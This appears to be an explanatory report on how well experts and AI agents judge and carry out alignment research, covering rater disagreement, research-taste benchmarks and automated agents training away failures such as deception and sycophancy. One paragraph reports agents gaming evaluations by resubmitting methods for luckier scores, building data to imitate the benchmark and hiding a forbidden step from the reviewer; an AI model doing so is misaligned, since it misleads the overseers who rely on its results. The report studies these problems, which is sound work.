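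A tie is hard to interpret when judges often disagree. In a separate test, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the tie could mean either that the proposals were equally good or that the researchers couldn't tell good ones from bad.

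### Why the researchers disagreed

The recorded discussions give a better idea of what extra expert time could achieve. Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements and sorted them by main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
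| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading and clearer writing could remove most of the misreadings and confusion, which together caused 23% of the disagreements. Specialists in the topic would be more likely to know the earlier work. But 44% of the disagreements came from different expectations or priorities, and rereading the proposal is unlikely to resolve those. An experiment can test whether a technique generalises, but the funder has to decide whether importance should count for more than feasibility.

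If one researcher gives a proposal 4 and another gives it 2, the scores don't show which of these causes explains the gap. A developer needs the comments or the discussion to know what to buy next. Written reasons are therefore useful even when they don't bring the experts closer to agreement.

### Replacing the judgment with a measurement

Models do much better at research when experiments determine who is right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for its compute advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times.

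This doesn't contradict the results on research proposals. Sherburn set the problem in advance and scored progress on it, while the safety researchers had to judge which problems and approaches were worth pursuing. *TasteVal* also includes newer models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found a similar advantage on safety problems that benchmarks can measure. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, saw the scores and tried again. The researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's general ability.

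In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

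The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so the comparison mainly shows the value of fast, measurable feedback. That feedback was also cheap. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost $960 for 48 hours, excluding the computers used for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at $150 an hour. The agents tested more than 150 methods for nine of the ten failures.

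A measurement can still reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a report on three projects at Arcadia Impact, describes similar cheating. It also warns that one run can produce a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and that researchers who look through them often get the wrong impression. Checking for cheating can therefore take a lot of reading too.

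Experts also have to decide what to measure. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can delegate problems with an easily checked score to AI, and spend the time they save designing new measures and working out which risks matter. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids paying experts for each verdict by comparing models' proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish. But this rewards predicting what a field will do, which may not be what it should do.

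### Finding out which difficulty applies

A developer could test what makes a task hard before buying thousands of judgments. Several experts could judge the same 50 items quickly, then another 50 of similar difficulty with as much time as they want. If their accuracy improves greatly, the task was hard mainly because the work is slow to read. If specialists do well and general experts do not, the task needs rare skill. If specialists with plenty of time still disagree, and their comments show that they expect different results, the developer should pay for an experiment.

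Such a test needs some items with known answers, because experts can agree and still be wrong. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI sabotages the work. They point out that studies share assumptions and methods, agents share training data, and human researchers share biases, so their errors will often coincide. If three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly declaring a system safe, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. If the studies all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that figure could be as much as 10%.

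A developer could test how well experts judge research proposals by giving them proposals from finished projects, with the results removed, and checking how often they predict which projects succeeded. The developer would have to exclude experts who already know the results, and success in past projects may be a poor guide to research on much more capable models. But the test would show whether the experts' judgments predict project outcomes as well as each other's opinions.
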